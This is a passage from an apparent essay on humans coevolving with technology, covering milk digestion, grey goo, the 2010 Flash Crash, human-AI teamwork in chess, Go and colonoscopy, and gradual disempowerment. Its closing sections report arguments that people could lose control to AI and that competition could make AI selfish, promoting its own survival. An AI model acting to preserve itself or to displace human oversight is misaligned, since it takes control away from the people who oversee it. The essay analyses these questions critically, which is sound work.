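Evershed and colleagues estimate that, across the whole region they studied, the variant had an advantage of 1.1% to 1.7% per generation of 28 years. If the advantage was 1.5%, then for every 1,000 copies of the ordinary version that reach the next generation, an equal starting number of copies of the variant leaves 1,015. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies therefore grows by 1.5% each generation. If the variant starts at 1% of all copies, a ratio of 1 to 99, the ratio after *n* generations is 1.015ⁿ to 99.

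| Generations | Years | Variant's share of all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2,800 | 4% |
| 200 | 5,600 | 17% |
| 300 | 8,400 | 47% |
| 400 | 11,200 | 80% |

In the first generation the share rises from 1% to about 1.015%, too small a change for any villager to notice. It reaches half after about 8,600 years. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* gives a later estimate of the advantage, 1.94%, which would shorten this to about 6,700 years. The example leaves out chance, migration and the fact that one copy of the variant is enough to digest milk. Including these would change the figures, but the spread would still take thousands of years.

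The same percentage also measures the loss. With an advantage of 1.5%, for every 1,000 copies of the variant that reached the next generation, an equal starting number of ordinary copies left about 15 fewer. Those copies were missing mostly because people died too young to have children, or to have as many as they otherwise would have. The population adapted because some of its members left fewer descendants than others, not because drinking more milk gave anyone the variant.

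### Cheese was faster

People were making cheese, which contains less lactose than fresh milk, about 3,000 years before lactase persistence became common. Farmers on the River Vistula, in what is now Poland, were using pottery strainers between about 5400 and 4800 BC. *4000 years of human dietary evolution in central Germany* describes food residues from these vessels and notes that cheese would have suited people without lactase persistence.

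Some populations have never needed a genetic adaptation to consume dairy. Dairying is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, although lactose tolerance has never been common there (Callaway, 2022, *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*). In China, where very few people carry the genetic variant for lactose tolerance, milk consumption rose more than 25-fold in five decades, less than two generations.

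In the roughly six generations since Butler published his letter about machines in 1863, a gene variant with a 1.5% advantage would have risen from 1% of copies to about 1.1%. Natural selection on human genes will therefore do almost nothing to help people adjust to AI over the coming decades. They will have to rely on faster changes, such as new laws, habits and skills, and people can gain or lose a skill within one lifetime.

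### Fires don't learn to escape

A campfire that spreads to dry grass can become a runaway technology. But fires don't inherit traits that helped earlier fires spread, so they are no better at escaping our control than they were a million years ago. Milk pots do nothing unless somebody uses them. Cows act on their own, but farmers largely decided which ones bred.

People therefore had a very long time to get used to things that didn't respond to their precautions. A fire didn't find new ways to spread because a family had put stones around the hearth. But a machine that acts can adjust to what people do. A program that sends out fraudulent messages can try thousands of wordings overnight, keep the ones that people answer, and try others when people learn to recognise those. We can't learn from cooking or dairying how well people cope with a technology that changes in response to them.

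Cooking and milk show that a technology can change human biology without anyone planning it, and that people can come to depend on the technology. But coevolution with machines won't necessarily turn out well just because coevolution with fire did. These earlier changes look like successes to us because we are descended from the people who survived them, while those who died of burns, or of drinking milk in a famine, might have judged them differently.

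Unlike fire, a program can respond to people. This difference doesn't show that machines will turn on us, because a program may respond by serving people better.

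## Self-replicating nanomachines and the Flash Crash of 2010

In the early 2000s, newspapers and novels warned of microscopic self-replicating machines that would consume all living things, but nobody has ever built one. In May 2010, trading programs helped drive US share prices down faster than anyone could react, a danger that few people outside finance had been worrying about. These two cases were picked for their contrast, so they can't be used to estimate how often popular fears are right. They do show that the public can fear a machine that doesn't exist and overlook one that causes harm.

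### Grey goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler described the first danger in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a machine smaller than most bacteria that builds things by placing atoms and, with the right instructions, could copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his estimate of how long this would take. He put the machine's parts at fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, about as fast as bacteria divide in good conditions.

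Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying at 1,000 seconds each. Because the copies also make copies, the number of machines doubles every round and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, after 36 rounds. If only the first machine made copies, there would be 37. If the 69 billion machines consisted mostly of carbon, together they would weigh little more than a milligram. After 66 doublings, in the nineteenth hour, they would weigh more than a tonne. In theory, they would outweigh the Earth before the end of the second day.

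The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every new machine has the materials and energy to build the next. Bacteria also replicate, but they run out of food before they can outweigh the Earth. Drexler knew this, but he worried about a machine that could feed on living things outdoors. He warned that such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as grey goo.

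In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out what would slow self-replicating nanomachines down. He thought the machines would consume living things rather than rock, because living things contain both carbon and energy. But the designs he examined also needed sulphur, which makes up 4% to 8% of their weight and only 0.2% of a human body. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower.

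Distance would also slow the machines, which would need about a month to spread across the planet on the wind from a single laboratory. Somebody who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to about 40 minutes, so distance protects much better against an accident than against an attack.

Heat is the most important limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of these machines would give off about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. Once the machines had consumed half of all life on Earth, one more doubling would consume the rest. If that doubling took only 12 days, the waste heat would raise the Earth's average surface temperature to the boiling point of water and cook the organisms the machines feed on. To keep the warming to about 4°C, roughly what he thought climate scientists would notice at once, the whole process would have to take about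 20 months.

Unless someone finds a far more efficient way of building them, this rules out Drexler's "matter of days". But 20 months is still fast enough to end most life on Earth if nobody intervenes. Freitas concluded that people could notice in time in every scenario he examined. But in one of them, solar-powered machines float in the air and build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide. By his figures, they would go from blocking 1% of sunlight, which existing instruments could detect, to blocking practically all of it in only about three and a half hours. Better dust monitors might give an earlier warning. His remedy was to have a fleet of defensive nanorobots, which don't exist either, drag nets through the whole atmosphere.

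His best reason for calm was that a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would be so hard to build that it was very unlikely to arise by accident.

### How the alarm rose and faded

In April 2000, the month Freitas dated his paper, *Wired* published an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that people should give up some research because its products might copy themselves out of control. Science-fiction writers also took up the idea. University of Toronto Magazine cites Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and infect people. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was afraid of grey goo. He wrote the following year that he had never used the phrase and didn't believe in the scenario.

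In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published the paper *Safe exponential manufacturing*. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler still held that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics, but the paper argued that large-scale manufacturing didn't need them. The alternative was a desktop factory. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, describes how such a factory would join tiny parts into larger ones in several steps to make a product such as a laptop. Its machines would be fixed in place, like robots on a car assembly line, and people would have to supply the chemicals and instructions, so a piece separated from the factory could do nothing.

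Phoenix and Drexler's paper also answers Butler's point about how useful a machine that reproduces would be, because it offers people a way to get that usefulness without making the machine independent. This removes the main reason a sensible company might build a dangerous replicator, but someone who wants to destroy things would still have a reason to build one. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to ban dangerous replicators, but they thought nanotechnology weapons were a bigger problem.

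Some fear of grey goo remains. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum post, argues that even if Drexler's machines are impossible, an advanced AI could design fast-growing replicators out of living cells and larger machines. Nobody can yet test what such an AI could design. So far, nobody has observed grey goo, though its mechanism works in theory.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

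The US futures regulator (CFTC) and stock-market regulator (SEC) investigated the Flash Crash together. Their main report, listed in CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, came out on 30 September 2010. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary, which the account below mostly follows. All times are in New York time.

Share prices were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had also dropped, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

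At 2:32 a mutual fund company, identified by The New York Times as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand.

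The program sells more when trading is heavy, as if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If other traders then start passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves and the count rises to 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyers have appeared.

Something like this happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs can buy and resell in a fraction of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They don't like to hold much for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts. The price fell 3% in four minutes. Then these firms began trading with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price dropped another 1.7%, and offers to buy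 fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain this safeguard in *The Flash Crash*. Many investors leave instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. When there are few buyers, one such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. If such a chain would move the price by more than six index points, the software suspends trading. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopens with an auction. On 6 May the price steadied after the pause and soon began to rise. The fund's program reacted to neither the fall nor the recovery, and kept selling until about 2:51.

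Many individual shares went on falling. Trading firms' programs had paused, as they were set to do after extreme price moves, and staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Sell orders then met "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post only because the rules require them to quote something. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, recorded a price of one cent for the consulting firm Accenture just before 2:48, when the E-Mini was already recovering. The New York Stock Exchange had by then slowed its trading in Accenture, but orders moved to other exchanges.

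Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Trades closer to the 2:40 prices stood, so an investor whose shares had sold at half price got nothing back.

This was a runaway technology in the sense used here, because most of the fall took less than five minutes and people needed longer than that to understand it. It was also hostile, since the programs acted against the interests of many of the people whose shares they sold. But it involved no ill will. The fund's program, which WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called "the face of evil behind the crash", did exactly what it was set to do. The crash was also not a catastrophe, since the main indices closed about 3% down.

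### Who or what was to blame

Slides from an early presentation by Andrei Kirilenko, also titled *The Flash Crash*, cite a June 2010 survey in which more than 80% of US financial advisers mainly blamed reliance on computers and high-frequency trading. But the slides conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues later reported that these traders had reacted to prices the same way on 6 May as on the three days before. They and similar firms never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

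On this evidence, the high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour, but they may still have made the crash worse. Reselling within seconds is harmless on a calm day but can deepen a fall when buyers are scarce. The research also does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators based part of their report on an early version of it.

The market-data company Nanex disputed the role of the fund's program, arguing that it placed only orders that waited for buyers, never orders to sell at once at whatever price was on offer. Kirilenko and colleagues cite another study that found that the program used both kinds of order in about equal numbers.

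Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader from Hounslow in west London, of manipulating the E-Mini by "spoofing". Spoofing means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, and says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. That caution is right, because Sarao admitted manipulating the market from 2009 to 2014, and nearly all the days on which he did so passed without a crash.

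The most likely explanation is still a large, careless sale in a nervous market, made worse by programs that reacted to each other. Arresting Sarao would have been enough if he had been the whole cause, but if the crash came from the way ordinary programs interact, the market needs a way to slow or stop trading automatically.

Regulators responded mostly with measures to restrain sudden price moves. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC announced trading pauses for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved too far too quickly. It also banned stub quotes in late 2010, and from 2013 exchanges replaced the pauses for single shares with moving limits on how far a price could go. In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly was surprised that the September report didn't recommend more rules, but an advisory committee published recommendations in February 2011.

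The new brakes also caused some trouble. On 24 August 2015 they halted trading more than 1,200 times, and with so many shares and funds stopped, traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth.

### Were past panics wrong?

People often answer the fear of AI by arguing that earlier generations panicked about new technologies and were mostly wrong, so we are probably wrong now. The fear of grey goo looks like a good example.

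The psychologist Amy Orben gives a careful account of the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). A new technology alarms parents, and politicians ask scientists for evidence. The scientists start more or less from scratch instead of building on earlier studies of radio and television. Before they can agree on an answer, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead. One of Orben's examples is a 1941 paper in which an American doctor claimed that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to film and radio crime dramas.

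Orben's account supports the argument less than it seems to. Her main complaint is that research comes too late to guide anyone, not that the worries are always false. When a panic ends because people have moved on to the next one, that doesn't show the worry was wrong. Her examples also mostly concern how media affect the young, and a poor record of predicting how radio would affect children is little evidence about machines that copy themselves.

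The argument also depends on which cases people count. We tend to call a fear a panic if it turns out to be wrong and a warning if it turns out to be right, as with asbestos, so a list of past panics will consist mostly of mistaken fears. Such a list also leaves out harm that few people saw coming, such as the Flash Crash.

A feared event can also fail to happen because people took the fear seriously, so its absence doesn't prove that the warning was exaggerated. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects us from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of these gases, and the layer is now slowly recovering.

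But anyone can claim that precaution prevented a disaster, so the claim needs evidence. In the ozone case, scientists had measured the damage over Antarctica before governments acted. The "millennium bug" is harder to judge. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and on 1 January 2000 little went wrong. Countries that had done much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary, although those countries may have been using software repaired elsewhere. Precaution deserves little credit for the absence of grey goo, because nobody was close to building it.

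The track record is least informative about the worst outcome, extinction. If people on each of 1,000 planets invented something with a 30% chance of killing them all, people on about 700 planets would survive, and historians on every one of those planets could truthfully write that predictions of extinction had always been wrong. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. The philosopher Teruji Thomas replies that survival is still evidence of safety, because people are more likely to survive when the risk is low. He has a point, but the evidence from a single invention is weak. Survival is certain if the invention is harmless and 70% likely if it carries a 30% risk, so survival favours the first possibility over the second by only ten to seven.

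The fact that nobody would be left to record human extinction doesn't make a fear of it well founded. The same is true of an absurd fear, such as that the next microwave oven will end the world. It only means that the lack of any recorded human extinction is no reason for reassurance.

### When precaution does harm

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that precautions can have serious downsides, so we shouldn't try to guard against every danger that anyone can describe. He is replying to biologists and AI researchers who want to apply the precautionary principle to AI. In his view, following the principle means avoiding a new technology if we can think of a way for it to do serious harm, while ignoring the harm of going without it.

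Boudry blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because countries burned coal and gas instead. He says that bans on Golden Rice, which was genetically modified to supply vitamin A, led to tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. He also argues that governments killed people by suspending AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine over rare blood clots, because Covid itself caused far more clots.

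The nuclear example is the strongest. Technical problems also delayed Golden Rice, so its opponents can't be responsible for all the harm. Boudry wrongly includes Britain among the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. Denmark suspended it, but Britain kept using it and offered younger adults another one. Whether such a precaution is wise depends on what people can use instead. Avoiding the vaccine was sensible for a healthy 25-year-old who could get a different one soon, but a suspension could be fatal for an 80-year-old with no alternative.

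Boudry also attacks a stronger version of the precautionary principle than the one governments signed. He traces the principle to the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". That wording already requires people to consider cost. His criticism still applies to those who quote the principle without the words "cost-effective".

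Boudry accepts some precautions. He notes that even Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and long-standing critic of the precautionary principle, accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle" for truly terrible and irreversible risks. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can copy themselves. As with the ban on dangerous replicators that Phoenix and Drexler wanted, people would lose little as long as they can get the benefits more safely.

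Some precautions take so little effort that they are worth taking even if nobody can correctly predict the disaster. The exchange that paused E-Mini trading for five seconds had installed its safeguard without knowing whose program would trigger it.

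## Chess, Go and colonoscopy: what working with machines does to people

On the more hopeful evolutionary views, people and machines will do well by working together. Researchers can test this in chess, Go and medicine, where people have worked with machines for years and records exist. Everything described below happened within about twenty years, so the changes were in people's skills and habits, not their genes.

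### The amateurs who beat the grandmasters

In June 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament, in which players could use any computers and any human help. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398). Some of their opponents were grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind should score about one point in 300 games.

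The pair explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran several chess programs on three ordinary computers and usually picked three or fewer moves to examine, either from their own experience or because the programs agreed on them. Each man explored different moves, and then they compared the programs' evaluations. They knew which kinds of position each program evaluated badly, and they sometimes overruled them all. In the decisive game of the final, they played a queen move although nearly every program rated a pawn move higher. Stephen had tested their opening in hundreds of practice games.

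Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who had started this kind of computer-assisted chess, discussed the tournament in an essay quoted in Hear Ye!'s *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). He concluded that weak players with a machine and a good method had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a machine and a worse method. People often shorten this to "human plus machine beats either alone", which leaves out the method.

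One tournament is weak evidence for either version. ZackS, as the pair called themselves, took the four-game final with one win and three draws. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a much larger sample, comparing 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers alone. It uses a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred moves. But they did slightly worse than the computers on two measures of how much their mistakes weakened their positions. The computers that did best on those measures had played test matches with more thinking time, so the comparison was a little unfair to the teams. Humans probably added something in those years, though less than the story of the two amateurs suggests.

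### How long the human helped

The human contribution lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how it ended. Jon Edwards, who had just won the 32nd world championship, used to win by out-researching his opponents. In one game he reached a position for which a respected opening book gave only one move. The programs of the time rated that move highly because it won a pawn, but it led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame, too many moves ahead for the programs to detect.

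Programs built on neural networks, which learn to judge positions from examples, have made such wins very rare. Edwards took the title with only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error. Of the 136 games in that championship, 119 were draws, according to an article reposted on Slashdot. Edwards writes that strong events now regularly end without a win.

The draws don't quite prove that the human has become useless. If both players have excellent programs, and chess is a draw with good play, most games will be drawn whether or not the humans add anything. A direct test would match a program alone against the same program with a human partner. Some contributors to the forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* think humans still help, for example by finding mistakes in opening books and steering opponents into them. Edwards used to do this, but he says it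 has nearly stopped working.

In 2018 the essayist Gwern Branwen predicted that no combination of human and machine would stay useful for more than ten years. avturchin (2018) posted the claim to a forum in *Gwern about centaurs*, and somebody objected that you can't generalise from a game with fixed rules to everything people do. Gwern replied that Kasparov shouldn't have generalised from chess either, then. By Edwards's account, people went on adding something in slow chess until about 2021, sixteen years after the amateurs' win, so Gwern was right that their usefulness would end, but ten years was too short.

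### What Go players learned

Go players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more of it than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Unlike freestyle chess players, Go professionals don't use programs during games, but they do study with them, so their games show what people can learn from a machine.

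Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to choose the best move and to estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. They scored the quality of the human's decision by subtracting the difference from 100. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human scores 97.

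They also measured novelty by finding the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first departed at move 10 scores 50 and one that did so at move 20 scores 40.

Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. As it rose, players also began to leave known sequences earlier. The team estimates that the first new move in a game used to lower the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points compared with other moves, and later lowered it by only about 0.1. Familiar moves improved too, and new moves remained slightly worse.

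At least some of the improvement must come from better judgement rather than from memorising the programs' moves. To test for memorisation, Shin and colleagues set aside the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had improved in the same way. So had moves 21 to 50. By then nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before, so players can't have memorised the answer.

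However, the study has no comparison group, since AlphaGo's victory affected every professional at once. It can show that players improved after 2016, but not how they would have played without the machines. KataGo, which judged the play, may also rate players too highly if they have picked up the style of a similar program, though this can hardly explain the whole change.

*Computers and chess masters* describes another study, with something closer to a comparison group. Go players who had no access to the new programs while serving in the Korean army did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and military duties take time away from studying Go. But the same review reports that decision quality began to rise only when a strong free program came out in early 2017, which also suggests that players improved by using the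 programs. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that access helped because players could see how a program reached its moves. Seeing the moves alone may not have helped much.

A later study, *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), examined the first eight moves of nearly 70,000 professional games and found that players adopted new patterns but became less varied. Players can become more original and more alike at once, since a professional can start with the same six fashionable moves as everyone else and still play something unprecedented at move nine. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) used more than 118,000 games going back to 1600 and found that AI had only a modest, brief effect on the choice of openings. But it looked at the first two moves, where there is least room for change.

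The most recent study also gives reason to doubt the date. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how entangled positions were. They had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each part of the board, placed a stone at random, and noted which areas changed together. If many did, a single move could affect several battles at once. Professionals have played more entangled positions since AlphaGo, but the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were still weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't have started it. Players also still make more mistakes as the fighting gets complicated, so professionals may have learned to enter difficult positions sooner than they learned to handle them.

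The Go players benefited more from their machines than the correspondence chess players did, at least in skill. Professionals who studied with a strong program became better players, while Edwards had almost nothing to add to what his program could do. The outcomes differed because Go professionals still have to choose their own moves in tournaments. Outside games, an employer can often choose between training a person with a machine and letting the machine do the work.

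### When the pair does worse than the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how people did alone, how AI did alone and how the two did together. On average the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better alone. On a test where scores typically vary by about 10 points from the average, the pairs would score about 6 points higher than people alone and 2 points lower than the better partner.

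Two experiments in the review, which used the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants, show how this happens:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In nearly all the experiments, the AI made a suggestion and the person decided. Across all the experiments, pairs did better than either partner alone when the human was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who knew birds could correct the machine, while people barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews overruled it when it was right. Explaining the AI's suggestion or giving its confidence level made no significant difference.

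Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options, but slightly better when creating something, such as a text or a picture. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

The results behind the average varied widely, and most of the experiments used systems that are now out of date. The review also left out tasks that people can do only with AI, or AI only with people, where a partnership should be most valuable. Only three experiments assigned each partner in advance the part of the job it did best, and they produced too few results to show whether this helped.

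The results should still depend on whether the person or the program is better at the task, even as the systems change. When a program improves until it beats the people it works with, the task becomes like the one in the hotel row rather than the one in the bird row. The person may still do better with the program's help, but the employer no longer benefits from keeping a person on the task.

### Colonoscopy with the machine switched off

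During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and patients whose doctors find more of them are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors in randomised trials consistently found more adenomas when using these programs, although nobody yet knows whether this prevents deaths.

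*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of whether using AI affects doctors' unaided skill. The team compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

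This was an observational study, so it can't show that AI caused the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but they could not adjust for anything they had not recorded. For example, if the centres had become busier and doctors had hurried, detection would have fallen without anyone losing skill. A randomised trial could have settled this by introducing AI in half of a larger group of centres and comparing unaided examinations in both halves over the same months.

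*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by thirteen doctors in Norway, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The Polish study used a different measure, so the figures below can be compared within each row but not between the countries.

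| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the team found that these doctors' unaided detection rate was about the same afterwards as before. The experienced doctors neither benefited from the AI nor got measurably worse after using it. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary, fading as doctors readjust to working without AI.

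The Norwegian study can't rule out a lasting loss. It had few doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did under 30 examinations in the last phase. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may have paid it too little attention to become reliant on it and lose skill.

Learning with AI may affect doctors differently from switching to it later. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, too few to tell whether the training or the doctors' own ability made the difference.

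Patients could still benefit from AI overall even if the loss of skill is real. Suppose AI raises detection by five percentage points when it is on, the improvement the Norwegian team had hoped for, and lowers unaided detection by the six points seen in Poland. A clinic would then have a higher overall detection rate if it used AI in more than six examinations out of eleven. Results would be worst if doctors had got used to AI but used it in only a minority of examinations. A clinic that used AI every time would benefit until the system failed, when its doctors would detect less than they had before AI was introduced.

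### If institutions stop needing people

None of these machines was hostile, and most people who worked with them benefited. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could still lose control of their societies through many such changes, even if each one is reasonable.

The argument is that institutions serve people because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. These people can strike, emigrate or refuse an order, so institutions have a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work, the government can tax the companies that own the machines, and a strike no longer disrupts much, so that reason weakens even if no machine escapes or wishes anyone harm. Institutions that still try to keep people in the work fall behind those that don't, as Butler's manufacturer did when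 he refused a better machine. The changes also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

People might or might not become poor in this process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to live. A society might instead give everyone a comfortable income but no say in anything, which is roughly what Butler expected in 1863 when he compared our future to that of well-kept horses.

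The argument depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that progress will continue uninterrupted. If AI stalled while firms still needed people for part of every job, workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

A more basic reply is that owners, voters and regulators can direct machines even if nobody needs their labour. A company's shareholders don't work in its factory, but they can dismiss its managers. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Rights can therefore protect people who are not economically useful. Regulators can overrule an entire industry, as they did by banning leaded petrol.

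This reply is good, but it covers less than it seems to. Control by owners is still human control, but that would be little comfort to most people, who own no significant share of an AI company. Pensioners also live among workers who pay the taxes and expect to retire themselves. A country where hardly anyone's work matters would be new. The closest existing cases are states that live on oil or gas, and their outcomes differ. Qatar provides generously for its citizens but gives them little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, although it still taxes wages heavily. Strong institutions may survive if they are in place before the money arrives.

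Both sides expect more automation, so that alone won't show who is right. They disagree about what happens to people who still have their votes but whose work nobody needs. Researchers could compare countries with similar constitutions in which AI replaced workers at different speeds, and check whether government decisions still followed public opinion as closely as before. If they did, even where wages had become a small part of the economy, that would be strong evidence for the reply. If elections continued on schedule but had less and less effect on policy, that would support Kulveit and colleagues.

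Another test is whether people can still stop using a machine. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for months and did about as well as before, so removing it was easy. A hospital that had stopped training people to find polyps could not do the same, even if its board or the health ministry ordered it to. Researchers could record how often voters, boards or regulators decide to withdraw an AI system, how long withdrawal takes and what it costs. If the cost rose year after year, people would still have the formal power to withdraw AI systems but would become less able to afford to do so.

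A lack of such decisions would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that people were satisfied or that they had adjusted their aims to what the machines provide, as Winner warned. To tell these apart, someone would have to ask people, before the machines arrive, what they want from a school or a court, and later compare their answers with what they get. Shin and colleagues could measure AI's effect on Go only because professionals had been recording their moves for decades.

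## Dogs, digital organisms and evolving AI: the dispute over domestication

The Polish hospitals chose their colonoscopy program and could have switched to another or gone without. Such choices also determine which programs spread and which disappear. This was the weak point in Butler's letter of 1863. Since 2023 AI researchers, biologists and philosophers have argued over whether selection by people keeps AI acting in our interest, and how long people will continue to do the selecting.

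### How competition could produce selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will make AI selfish even while people do the selecting. By "selfish" he means that a system promotes its own survival and copying at the expense of others, whether or not it feels anything. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before they attack it.

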